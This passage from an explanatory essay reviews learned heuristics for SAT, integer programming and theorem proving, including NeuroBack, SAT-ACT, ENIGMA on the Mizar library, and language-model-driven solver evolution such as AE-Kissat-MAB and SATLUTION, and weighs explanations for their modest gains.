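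Two further tests show that the network helped when its scores occasionally corrected the search, but did harm when they replaced the solver's fast feedback. When the researchers replaced the network's predictions with random scores, MiniSat solved only a handful of problems, so the predictions contained real information. But when they let the network's scores override MiniSat's usual rule for a fifth of a second longer after each query, MiniSat solved less than a third as many problems as it did with no network.

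### Fewer calls to the network

Later systems made few calls to the network. NeuroBack, by Wenxi Wang and colleagues, runs its network once, before the search starts. It predicts the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment, and the solver uses the predictions to decide which value to try first. Its developers reported that NeuroBack helped Kissat solve up to 5.2 percent more problems from the 2022 competition and up to 7.4 percent more from the 2023 competition. This was a much harder test than NeuroCore's because Kissat was among the best solvers of the time. Eriksson and colleagues describe NeuroBack as one of the few learned methods to reduce a leading solver's running time on large industrial instances.

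Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, also call the network once, but use its output throughout the search. The network gives each variable a preferred value and a weight, and the solver multiplies its own changing score for the variable by that weight at every decision. Training needs no human examples. The researchers try several sets of weights on the same formula, count how many decisions the solver makes with each, and adjust the network toward the sets that needed fewer. The method, called RLAF, more than doubled solving speed in some cases. Because the comparisons were with the same solver without guidance, on particular families of problems, they do not show an improvement on the best solver across a varied collection.

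Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, compare several of these methods inside one modern solver, CaDiCaL 3.0.0. They used small generated formulas of three types: one purely random and two that imitate structures found in industrial problems. They also report how long each network took. This makes it possible to estimate how slow the unaided solver would have to be before the network paid for itself, treating the reduction in propagations as a reduction in running time:

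| Method | Network calls | Change in propagations: random | Community structure | Popularity structure | Network time per formula | Unaided solving time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | up to 5 | −39% | −5% | −21% | 48–109 ms | 0.12–2.1 s |
| RLAF | 1 | −27% | −21% | −19% | 15–24 ms | 0.06–0.11 s |
| SAT-ACT | up to 5 | −42% | −19% | −42% | 69–101 ms | 0.17–0.54 s |

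CaDiCaL often solves these formulas within a few milliseconds. All three networks reduce the search but make the solver slower overall, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge about their own. NeuroCore saves 39 percent of the propagations on one type of formula but only 5 percent on another.

Harder formulas take long enough to repay the network's cost, but there the reduction in search tends to fade. Sun and colleagues applied their trained networks without further training to larger formulas, mostly with 200 to 400 variables. With up to three calls per run, the reduction in conflicts fell from 38 to 28 percent on the random type, from 11 to 4 percent on the community type, and from 33 to 4 percent on the popularity type. (On the last of these the typical formula still improved a great deal, so a few very hard ones must have dominated the total.)

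Eriksson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to predict a good initial order for guessing variables, using random formulas with 20 to 40 variables. The predicted order sometimes cut the work by more than half on formulas with up to 200 variables, but the benefit shrank quickly on larger ones. On a mixed collection of generated problems, it cut the work by 10 to 20 percent on the easier instances and made no clear difference on those that took more than about 100,000 propagations. It did not significantly improve either MiniSat or CaDiCaL on the 2024 SAT Competition problems.

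They suggest two causes: large instances are harder to predict, and a long search gives the solver's own rules time to overwrite the network's suggestions. To test the second, they had MiniSat restore a suggested order at every restart, roughly once per thousand conflicts. This made results worse on the larger instances, because it overrode the better information the solver had by then gathered from its own conflicts.

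The most demanding recent test of learned guidance on varied problems is SAT-ACT's own. For training, Sun and colleagues stop a solver in the middle of a run, try different next guesses from exactly the same point, and see which of them lead to less work. They trained a separate network in this way on competition problems from 2017 to 2022, then tested it on those from 2023 to 2025. Each network call took 8 to 10 seconds, and they allowed at most three per run:

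| Competition | CaDiCaL alone | CaDiCaL with SAT-ACT | PAR-2 alone | PAR-2 with SAT-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 251 | 251 | 4,171 | 4,151 |
| 2024 | 264 | 266 | 3,989 | 3,952 |
| 2025 | 253 | 256 | 4,214 | 4,095 |

On the 752 problems that both versions solved, the guided one took 10 percent less time in total, including the time spent waiting for the network, so on hard problems the guidance can save more time than it takes. The guided version solved 21 problems that the unguided one missed, and the unguided version solved 16 that the guided one missed. That gain is too small to mean much, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Taken at face value, five extra problems over three sets amount to about three months of progress at the pace of past contest winners.

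The baseline was also not quite CaDiCaL at its best, because both versions ran with two settings changed from their defaults. One change kept the solver in a single style of search, without the alternation between styles that helped produce the 2016 jump in contest results.

Kimiaei and Kungurtsev read the literature more favorably. Their survey, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Assisting Solvers for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, concludes that learned heuristics consistently improve running time and the size of problem that solvers can handle. That conclusion fits the many results on specific families of problems better than it fits the competition results. The experiments may also understate what learning could do. Holden (2025), who wrote a book-length review of the field, complains in a workshop talk, *Applying Machine Learning to Improve SAT Solvers*, that a worrying amount of this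 research makes little attempt to tune its models' settings. He wonders how much improvement people have missed as a result.

### Slower steps in integer programming

If the main obstacle to learned guidance is the time it adds to each step, it should do better in MILP than in SAT. The linear program at each node of a MILP search takes far longer to solve than a SAT solver takes to make a guess. A network that takes a few milliseconds might therefore barely slow a MILP solver, even if it slowed a SAT solver a hundredfold.

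MILP researchers also had an existing rule that a network could learn from, called strong branching. It tests candidate variables by partly solving the linear programs that would result from splitting on each one. It produces small search trees but is usually too slow to use at every node. In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph network to imitate its choices in a fraction of the time. The solver SCIP ran faster with the network than with its standard branching rule on several families of generated problems, including set covering and combinatorial auctions, and the network continued to help on instances larger than those in its training data.

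SCIP was a leading academic solver, but the best commercial products were considerably faster, so this was not a win over the strongest MILP solver of the day either. The approach also relied on a GPU. Prateek Gupta and colleagues tested it on ordinary processors the following year and found that the graph network's choices were as good as before but took too long to compute for it to be competitive. They instead ran the network once, at the top of the search tree, and used a much smaller network at the nodes below. This hybrid cut running time by up to 26 percent compared with the best alternatives that used no GPU.

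Within MILP, the amount of computation a step takes predicts quite well which designs succeed, but it is less useful for explaining why such methods did not transform the field as a whole. Any developer whose customers keep solving the same kind of problem could in principle achieve a 26 percent saving, but MILP algorithms ordinarily improve by about that much in a year.

### Solvers that learn as they run

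The standard branching rule in SAT solvers is already a simple form of learning from feedback. Each variable has an activity score that rises whenever the variable is involved in a conflict, while the influence of older conflicts fades. The solver guesses a value for the unassigned variable with the highest score. Ganesh and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The branching rule makes the choices, and the resulting conflicts provide the reward.

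Researchers began to take this comparison literally in the mid-2010s, treating the choice of variable as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the ones that have paid well. Each variable is a machine, and choosing it earns a reward when it helps the solver learn a clause.

Holden sets out how one such rule, conflict history-based branching, works. When the solver assigns a variable v, it computes a reward:

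reward = β / (C − C(v) + 1)

Here C is the number of conflicts so far, and C(v) is the value of that count when v last helped produce a learned clause. The factor β is 1 if the assignment has just led to a conflict and 0.9 if not. Suppose there have been 1,000 conflicts. A variable that took part in the latest one and has just caused another earns a reward of 1. One that last took part at conflict 996 earns at most 1/5. The solver then moves the variable's score part of the way toward the reward:

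new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

If α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises a score of 0.5 to 0.55. The update takes a few arithmetic operations, so c stays very close to 1.

A successor, learning rate branching, rewards a variable for the share of recently learned clauses that it helped to produce. The 2016 competition winner used this rule, which was one of the changes behind that year's jump. Machine learning in this modest sense therefore contributed to the trend that deep learning did not break. Ganesh and colleagues write that leading solvers already use such heuristics, and judge that this work has had more impact than any other use of machine learning in the field.

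Another method Holden describes goes slightly further by fitting a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict whether a set of assignments will lead to a conflict. It updates the model by one small step per example, which is about as much computation as fits inside the solver's loop. Holden notes that more demanding methods often make better decisions but still slow the solver down.

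These bandit rules also leave less for deep networks to improve. They start with no information about a formula, but after one second they have processed thousands of its conflicts. A pretrained network has to supply information that the solver would not soon gather on its own, which may be why the networks help most at the start of a search and on small formulas. The bandit rules discard nearly everything when the run ends, so they don't improve with more data from other instances and could not have produced the kind of acceleration that larger training sets brought to vision and language.

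### A small network inside a chess program

In chess, a learned component did become part of a very fast search. NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") is a small network that evaluates positions. Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and the open-source chess program Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. Until then, Stockfish had evaluated positions with a formula that its developers wrote by hand and tuned over many years.

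The network needs little computation because most moves change only a few entries in its input, a long list recording where each piece stands in relation to the king. The program therefore adjusts the totals in the network's first and largest layer instead of recomputing them, and the remaining layers are tiny. All of it runs on an ordinary processor. Stockfish still searched fewer positions per second than before, but the slowdown was much less than a factor of ten.

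In the project's own test matches, the version with the network was about 90 Elo points stronger than the old version, with an expected score of about 63 percent against it. At the earlier pace of about 50 points a year, this was a little under two years of progress in one step. That is large for a single change to a mature program, but far short of a ten-year discontinuity. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written formula.

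NNUE supports the claim that the time per step matters, since its design consists largely of ways to speed up each evaluation. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that learning cannot improve a fast search. Stockfish already had one of the fastest and most carefully tuned searches in any field, and adding a learned component improved it immediately.

Chess programs did not strictly need fast search steps either. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat an earlier version of Stockfish in 2017, used a large network on specialized chips and examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. The hardware was too different for a clean comparison, but the match suggests that good enough judgment can make up for a value of c around 1,000, the figure in the SAT example above. No learned branching rule for SAT has reduced the search by close to that factor on competition problems.

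Part of the explanation is that chess programs rely on estimates more than SAT solvers do. A chess program can verify checkmate exactly but can seldom search that far ahead, so nearly every line it examines ends in an estimate, and better estimates improve all of these lines. A CDCL solver follows each line until it reaches a contradiction or a solution, so it doesn't need to estimate how promising an unfinished assignment is.

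The other part is how much the problems vary, which has little to do with speed or checking. Every game of chess uses the same board and rules, so a network trained once can be used in every game. A SAT solver may receive a circuit design one day and a student timetable the next, and what a network has learned from circuits may be useless for timetables.

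## The view that there was no natural data to learn from

If training a network on circuit problems helps it little with timetabling problems, solver developers may have had no training data comparable to what vision and language researchers had. Photographs all show the same physical world, where edges, shadows and surfaces behave alike whether the subject is a dog or a bus, so what a network learns from one picture helps with the next. Sentences likewise share a grammar, a vocabulary and a stock of facts. People had put billions of photographs and sentences online for their own reasons, much as weather stations and protein laboratories had built up archives of measurements.

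SAT formulas from different sources may share little beyond their file format. Variable 17 may stand for a wire in one formula and a lecture scheduled for Tuesday in another. Renumbering the variables doesn't change the problem, so their numbers carry no information, unlike the words in a sentence. On this view, deep networks would have transformed solvers too if there had been a large stock of related, labeled instances.

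### Scarce instances and expensive labels

AlexNet trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs. Guo and colleagues note that real SAT instances come mainly from the SAT Competition. A typical contest uses 400 instances, so at one contest a year, collecting 1.2 million would take 3,000 years.

Researchers have tried to generate realistic instances. G2SAT, one of the generators that Guo and colleagues review, treats a real formula as a graph, splits it into small trees, and learns to merge them into new formulas. The new formulas can share the structural features that researchers measured in the original, but those features may not include whatever made it hard to solve.

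A single formula can also supply many training examples. A SAT solver may go through 50 million conflicts in one 5,000-second run, and the NeuroCore researchers split problems into many easier ones. But even a million conflicts from one circuit lack the variety of examples drawn from many different problems.

Labels are also hard to obtain. A person can label a photograph in a few seconds, and text needs no labels when the task is to predict the next word, but labeling a formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable requires solving it. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev list the expense of collecting solver traces and optimal solutions as one of the field's persistent problems.

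A large company could have paid for the labeling, though. Labeling 1.2 million formulas at 5,000 seconds each would take one processor core 190 years, but a cluster with 1,000 cores could do it in about ten weeks. The harder problem is that spending more wouldn't produce labels for formulas that no solver can finish, and even contest winners leave many unfinished. A training set labeled by existing solvers therefore contains only problems that those solvers can already solve.

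Even a model with enough labeled examples may fail under distribution shift, when the instances it is used on come from a different distribution than its training examples. The fading gains on larger formulas that Eriksson and colleagues and Sun and colleagues measured are one example.

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, recorded a more drastic case with DiffUCO, a neural network that looks for large sets of unconnected nodes in a graph. On one type of graph with 300 nodes, DiffUCO matched the best result of any method. For the 1,000-node version, they used a DiffUCO model trained on a different distribution. It found sets of 56 nodes on average, while a simple hand-written rule found 107 and the best program 117. On another type of graph, a similar mismatch barely hurt DiffUCO's results. A developer therefore can't easily tell in advance which distribution shifts will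 be harmless.

### Why a fast generator must miss some instances

When data is scarce, the obvious solution is to write a program that generates as many labeled instances as needed. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved that if NP ≠ coNP, a standard conjecture of complexity theory, then any efficient program of this kind for an NP-hard problem generates instances only from an easier subproblem.

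The theorem depends on the unproven conjecture that NP and coNP are different classes. A yes/no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, which is also what "polynomial" means here.) SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. For SAT, that would require a short, checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and most researchers doubt that any proof format can always provide one.

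Now take a generator that reads some random bits and outputs a formula with a correct label, all in polynomial time. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that on the random bits r, the generator outputs the formula F with the label "unsatisfiable".
2. Anyone who has r can run the generator on it again and watch F come out with that label. Because the generator never mislabels anything, this proves that F is unsatisfiable.
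3. A polynomial-time program has time to read only polynomially many bits, so r is short, and rerunning the generator is quick. The random bits are therefore a certificate for F.
4. If the generator could produce every formula, every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate of this kind, and SAT would be in coNP. Since every problem in NP translates efficiently into SAT, NP and coNP would then be the same class, which contradicts the assumption.

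So the generator must miss some formulas. The formulas it can produce make up an easier problem than SAT, in which "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates. Running the generator for longer doesn't help, because it has no chance of producing the missing formulas. An efficient program also can't translate every formula into an equivalent one that the generator covers, because the random bits used to generate the translated formula would then certify the answer to the original.

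The difficulty lies entirely in generating unsatisfiable formulas. A generator can reach every satisfiable formula by picking an assignment and then writing clauses that the assignment satisfies. To produce unsatisfiable formulas, it could start from an obvious contradiction and disguise it step by step, but it would reach only formulas that can be turned back into the contradiction in equally few steps. The same reasoning applies to every NP-hard problem, meaning every problem into which all problems in NP can be translated efficiently.

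The blind spot can also make a model look better than it is. Yehuda and colleagues trained a model to decide whether the answers to one database query are always among the answers to another, which is an NP-hard problem. They enlarged their data set by augmentation, a common method that alters known examples without changing their labels. The model was right 94.2 percent of the time on test examples made the same way but did much worse on examples from other sources, so testing it only on augmented examples would have hidden its weakness.

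### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how many instances a generator misses or whether anyone would want to solve them. Whenever a CDCL solver proves a contest formula unsatisfiable, its log is a certificate of manageable length, so the formulas that solvers handle in practice already resemble the "easier" kind. The theorem doesn't rule out a network learning to solve those formulas faster than CDCL does, so it can't by itself explain why learned methods did worse than solvers on instances that the solvers finish.

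The theorem also applies only to generators that are both fast and correct. The solver that labeled NeuroSAT's training formulas is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but it works well on formulas with 40 variables. The limit does not apply to generating unlabeled formulas, because a program that writes clauses at random can produce any formula. Yehuda and colleagues leave open whether training on rewards, combining learning with search, or solving an easier sub-problem would avoid the limit.

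Training on rewards, as Tönshoff and Grohe did, means scoring what the program does without telling it the right answer. QuerySAT, another system that Guo and colleagues describe, needs neither labels nor a solver. It lets each variable take any value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) and computes a score for each clause:

clause score = 1 − the product of (1 − x) for each plain variable x and y for each negated variable y

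The formula's score is the product of its clause scores. For example, if the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or y" and both variables are at 0.5, each clause scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the formula scores 0.56. Raising y to 0.9 raises each clause to 0.95 and the formula to 0.90. With y at 1, the formula scores 1, meaning both clauses hold. Training rewards the network for raising the score, and the formula provides all the feedback. QuerySAT reached accuracies above 90 percent on several kinds of generated problems but, like NeuroSAT, it can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

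These methods remove the labeling obstacle and leave the other two. A network still needs many instances that resemble those it will meet later.

### Random graphs in unlimited supply

Random problems allow a direct test of the data explanation, because a researcher can generate as many as needed from exactly the test distribution. Wu and colleagues did this for maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph such that no two are connected. One application would be choosing as many radio masts as possible from a list without including any two that interfere with each other.

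The classical program in the comparison was KaMIS. Its stronger variant, ReduMIS, alternates between simplifying the graph, choosing nodes greedily, and running a local search that swaps nodes in and out to make room for more. ReduMIS isn't an exact solver in the sense used here, because it doesn't prove that its set is the largest possible, but anyone can check that the set is valid and count its nodes.

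For each combination of graph size and density, they trained the learned methods on 4,000 random graphs and tested them on eight new graphs from the same distribution. The learned methods had up to 96 hours, including training, on Nvidia A100 GPUs. ReduMIS had one thread of an ordinary processor and up to 24 hours. A bare greedy rule, which repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining connections, served as a baseline. The greedy rule and the learned methods each got 20 attempts per graph, and the best one counted. The table gives average set sizes for some of the settings:

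| Graph type | Nodes | Average connections per node | Greedy rule | ReduMIS | Best learned method | Learned result as share of ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 300 | 30 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 98% |
| Uniform random | 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.7 | 99% |
| Uniform random | 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 96% |
| Uniform random | 3,000 | 30 | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 96% |
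| RB, built to be hard | 800–1,200 | not given | 39.2 | 43.0 | 38.9 | 91% |

On graphs with 1,000 nodes and 100 connections per node, the best learned method was 4 percent behind the best program, while the greedy rule, the simplest anyone would try, was 9 percent behind. The learned method therefore closed about half the gap between the greedy rule and the best program. On the large RB graphs, all the learned methods did worse than the greedy rule.

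A lack of labels can't have been the problem either, because three of the four learned methods, including both that appear as the best in the table, train without solved examples. One of these three, LTFT, mostly learned the greedy rule of picking a node with the fewest connections, which it did more than 85 percent of the time on most of the denser uniform graphs. Applying local search to the networks' answers improved them, but in most cases they were still worse than ReduMIS's.

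These results count heavily against a shortage of data as a complete explanation. Here the instances were free, some of the training needed no labels, and the test graphs matched the training graphs, yet the classical program still won. There are some reservations. Four thousand graphs is a small training set by the standards of vision, and the developers of LwD, the learned method that did best overall, had reported beating KaMIS on very large and very sparse graphs, which Wu and colleagues did not test. (An earlier benchmark found the two about level there.)

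A supporter of the data view could also object that random graphs were never a fair substitute for natural data. Photographs are useful because they are full of regularities, while a uniform random graph has almost none beyond the number of connections each node has, which the greedy rule already uses. Hard graphs from real life would settle the question, but Wu and colleagues found that the collections large enough for training were easy. On graphs from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations, nearly all the methods tied, including the greedy rule.

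### A library of human mathematics

Automated theorem proving comes closer to that test, because its researchers do have a large natural collection of problems. Mathematicians have written proofs for fifty years in Mizar, a language precise enough for a computer to check. One much-used version of their library yields 57,880 problems, from trigonometry to the theory of ideals. They are stated in first-order logic, which can express statements such as "every number has a larger prime" as well as combinations of true and false statements.

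E, one of the leading provers, assumes that the theorem is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It keeps processed clauses in one pile and waiting clauses in another. At each step it picks a waiting clause, combines it with all the processed ones, and adds the results to the waiting pile. That pile soon becomes enormous, so E's success depends mainly on which clauses it picks.

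ENIGMA, an extension of the theorem prover E, learns which clause to process next. After each successful search, the clauses used in the proof become positive examples and the other processed clauses become negative ones, which gives thousands of labeled clauses without extra work. A model learns to tell the two apart, and the prover uses it to find more proofs, which become training data for the next round.

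Jakubův and Urban (2019) ran this loop over the whole library in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*. With ten seconds per problem, a well-tuned version of E proved 14,933 theorems. One round of learning raised the total to 20,366, and further rounds with larger models raised it to 25,397, a gain of 70 percent. The guided prover lost only 183 of the theorems the unguided one could prove. No learned method has produced a gain close to this size on the varied problems of a SAT contest.

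The baseline was a single strategy, but users normally run several in turn. In 60 seconds, the new strategy proved 18 percent more than the six best earlier strategies did when run for ten seconds each.

The model was a set of 200 boosted decision trees, not a deep network. Each tree scores a clause using features designed by people, such as how often a certain pattern of symbols occurs, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The following year, *ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) compared such trees with graph neural networks, with both running on one ordinary processor for ten seconds. The trees improved on plain E by 63 percent and the networks by 55 percent. The two were good at partly different problems, and adding the most complementary network to the best tree model yielded 2,045 more theorems.

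Neural networks outperformed the trees once GPUs did the scoring. *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021) describes a combination in which trees discard unpromising clauses and a network ranks the rest. The paper reports that this combination found 1,623 proofs on a set of unseen problems, 70 more than the best comparable result with trees alone.

*MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest accounting. It repeated Mizar40, a large evaluation from about 2013, on the same version of the library. In the harder of two settings, the system receives only the theorem and must find useful earlier results, or premises, in the library. The old system proved 40.6 percent of the theorems this way and the new one 58.4 percent, both with 420 seconds per problem. When the system also received the premises that the human author had used, at least one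 method proved 56 percent of the theorems in the old evaluation and 75.5 percent in the new one.

The researchers also report how well different provers did in the harder setting on 2,896 development problems. They chose each combination of runs using the same problems they scored it on, so all the figures below are a little optimistic. The Mizar40 figure comes from a different random sample.

| Method, with 420 seconds per problem | Share proved |
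|---|---|
| Mizar40 combination | 44.1% |
| E, default settings | 49.4% |
| Vampire, a rival prover | 53.0% |
| E with automatically tuned strategies | 54.6% |
| ENIGMA with boosted trees | 55.6% |
| ENIGMA with graph networks | 57.7% |
| Final combination | 60.4% |

Guiding the search with graph networks raised the share of theorems proved by three percentage points over tuned strategies with no trained model, and by two points over trees. Networks mattered more in choosing the premises, a step that benefited every method in the table except the first. The same prover found 1,089 proofs with premises chosen by a network and 870 with premises that a simple method borrowed from similar theorems. Simpler learners could provide most of the improvement in guidance, and deep networks added a useful amount more.

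Distribution shift did surprisingly little damage. Jakubův and colleagues tested their best model on 13,370 theorems from articles that Mizar authors had added later, more than half of which used new terminology. The model proved 5,934 of them, 58 percent more than the 3,751 that plain E proved. On the library it had trained on, its lead was 56 percent. The model ignores the names of symbols and uses only the structure of how they are combined, and mathematicians evidently still combine them in similar ways. According to the data view, a mixed set of SAT formulas lacks this kind of shared structure.

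People contributed less directly than they did with photographs. The model trained on more than three million proofs, nearly all of which the provers had found themselves. People had supplied tens of thousands of related problems of every degree of difficulty, so each round of learning brought a few more within reach. Training needed no generator and no labels for false statements. Requiring such labels would have been a problem because no program, however long it runs, can correctly label every statement in first-order logic as provable or not. This limit on labeling is stricter than the one Yehuda and colleagues proved for SAT, but learning was still useful.

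Even here, progress sped up but fell well short of a discontinuity in the long-run trend. Provers given the premises that the human author used could prove about 40 percent of the library in 2003 and 56 percent in 2013, a gain of 1.6 points a year. By 2021 the figure was 75.5 percent, about four years ahead of that pace. The estimate is rough because the 2003 experiments used an earlier version of the library and the later totals combine many programs.

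Mizar differs from a SAT contest in speed and prior tuning as well as in data. Guided by trees, E processes about 4,000 to 6,000 clauses a second, so it has more time for each choice than a SAT solver has, and a system needs to select premises only once per attempt. The tools had also been tuned less for this task. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) tried cvc5, a prover that substitutes concrete terms into general statements and passes the result to a solver for simpler logic. They proved 3,021 of the 14,163 problems that had defeated every earlier method, which raised the total from 75.5 to 80.7 percent. Networks helped choose premises in some runs, but most of the gain came from the different style of search, automated tuning of its settings, and rewriting the problems in other forms. Before any of the new tuning,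 cvc5 could already prove 1,534 of the hard problems.

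## The view that decades of engineering left little to gain

Provers improved quickly on the Mizar library partly because few people had tuned them for it. By contrast, rival teams have tuned SAT and MILP solvers on shared problems since the 1990s, so the deep networks that researchers tried on SAT in the late 2010s had to beat solvers with about 25 years of improvements.

SAT researchers also share improvements quickly. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2026) requires entrants to release their source code and describe any unusual techniques. Developers may build on other people's code without asking, if the copyright allows it, so a technique that wins one summer can be in every rival solver by the next. SMT-COMP, a sister contest for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories, requires teams that build on an existing solver to share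 their source code so that the original developers can adopt the improvements.

The names of past winners show this inheritance. In a 2024 talk, Armin Biere, one of Kissat's developers, listed the winners from 2016 to 2019 as maple-comsps-drup, maple-lcm-dist, maple-lcm-dist-cb and maple-lcm-disc-cb-dl-v3. Most of the extra letters stand for a technique that the latest team had added, such as "lcm" for learned clause minimization and "cb" for chronological backtracking. Kissat, which won in 2020, was a new program, but its developers had been writing solvers for many years and reused their earlier ideas. The University of Freiburg team notes that the runners-up it beat in 2024 were themselves descended from earlier versions of Kissat.

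Suppose an incumbent contains 20 improvements, each of which makes it 15 percent faster. If the gains multiply, the incumbent is about 16 times faster than the basic method. A newcomer with a central idea that makes it three times faster than the basic method, but without the 20 improvements, would still be more than five times slower than the incumbent and would look like a failure. Adding the same idea to the incumbent might triple its speed.

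### Why crowded fields rarely jump

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect steady progress. The essay is about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually, but the argument applies to anything that many people are trying to build. For most such things, a slightly worse version is easier to make, and if it is nearly as useful, someone will probably make it first. Each advance is then only a small improvement on the one before it.

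Christiano names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample and explains why they are a special case. Physics leaves a wide gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could build a bomb slightly better than the best chemical one and improve it gradually. SAT solving has no obvious gap of this kind. A developer can implement part of an idea, solve a few more instances, and enter the improved solver in the contest.

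In a series of published conversations with Christiano in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the quantities that improve smoothly are often not the ones that matter. A language model's error in predicting text may fall steadily for years while its practical abilities appear abruptly, and no one can predict from the smooth curve when they will appear. This objection is weaker for SAT, where the number of instances solved is fairly close to what users want.

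Yudkowsky made a more relevant argument in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, that whole professions can leave large gains untouched when nobody has both the means and the incentive to take them. Christiano's argument depends on many people looking for gains, and SAT solving may not be that crowded. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest had 26 sequential solvers (those that run on a single processor core), three of them from one team. If the field had already found nearly everything worth finding, an outsider with a modest budget should not be able to win.

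### Language models edit the incumbents

Language models provide a good test of this view because they can avoid two other obstacles to improving a solver but must still beat the engineering already in the best existing one. A model writes a new heuristic once, as ordinary code, and the solver then runs it at full speed. This avoids the delay of consulting a network during the search, which made many earlier attempts fail. It also gets around the shortage of formulas to train on, because the models learned to program from text and code.

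In *AutoSAT* (first circulated in 2024, published in a journal in 2026), Sun, Ye and colleagues first asked language models to write a complete solver. The models produced code that followed the basic CDCL loop but was too simple to compete. The researchers attribute this mainly to how little text the models could handle at once.

AutoSAT gives language models the source code of EasySAT, a solver of a few hundred lines, and asks for better versions of its heuristics. It tests each new version on a chosen set of problems and uses the results to guide the next request. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets, even after automated tuning of MiniSat's settings, but beat Kissat on only four. Kissat contains about fifteen more years of engineering than MiniSat, so this is fairly direct evidence that engineering matters.

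Much of the same team worked on a larger solver in *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025). Their system, AutoModSAT, divides the solver into modules small enough for a language model to work on. It did significantly better than Kissat and CaDiCaL on several sets of problems, though it too wrote its heuristics for particular kinds of problem.

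A contest is a harder test because the developers can't see the new instances in advance. AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track in 2025. Its developers, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), confirm in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers* that language models produced its changes. DeepSeek-R1 analyzed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 proposed new ones, and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. The framework made changes over many rounds, using ideas from genetic evolution.

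The starting point was Kissat-MAB, an existing variant of Kissat that uses a multi-armed bandit (MAB) method to choose between two standard branching rules when the solver restarts, based on how well each has performed. The models mainly rewrote the function that makes this choice, adding feedback that tracks recent gains. The rest of the solver came from the people who had developed Kissat and Kissat-MAB.

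The official results below include the two runners-up. Kissat-public was the Kissat developers' own entry. The split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances comes from the contest's separate rankings.

| Solver | Satisfiable solved | Unsatisfiable solved | Total solved | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 173 | 154 | 327 | 2,265 |
| Kissat-public | 163 | 158 | 321 | 2,423 |
| Kissat-VSA | 157 | 160 | 317 | 2,478 |

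The winner's whole lead came from satisfiable formulas, and it did slightly worse than both rivals on unsatisfiable ones. Its lead of six instances equals about one year of progress at the earlier pace of about six more instances a year. Two related entries, in which the models had changed how Kissat updates and rescales its variable scores, won no medal in the combined ranking, although one came third on unsatisfiable formulas.

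*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (Martins, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to write a MaxSAT solver without starting from an existing one. The solver, CoreForge, handles the unweighted form of MaxSAT, in which every clause counts equally. Martins discussed research papers with ChatGPT and had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, turn them into code. The algorithms he chose find groups of clauses that can't all hold together. CoreForge therefore still builds on the field's published ideas.

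### Seventy cycles of SATLUTION

SATLUTION gave language models much more freedom. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let them edit entire solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. The team, from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, started with five entrants from the 2024 contest, most of them versions of Kissat. Two Claude models did the work, one planning and one coding, in a repeated cycle:

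1. The planning model studies earlier results and writes down what to change and what effect it expects.
2. The coding model edits the source code.
3. The system compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 very easy formulas, looking for crashes and wrong answers.
4. The solver then attempts a larger set of past contest problems with known answers. A separate program checks each satisfying assignment and each proof of unsatisfiability.
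5. If everything passes, the solver runs on all 400 instances from the 2024 contest.
6. The models receive the results and use them to plan the next cycle.

The full test ran on a cluster of 800 processor nodes, enough to run two versions of the solver on all 400 instances at once, so it took no longer than the time limit for a single instance, about 83 minutes. All the cycles together used roughly 90,000 processor hours. Yu and colleagues estimate the total cost, including the language models, at under $20,000.

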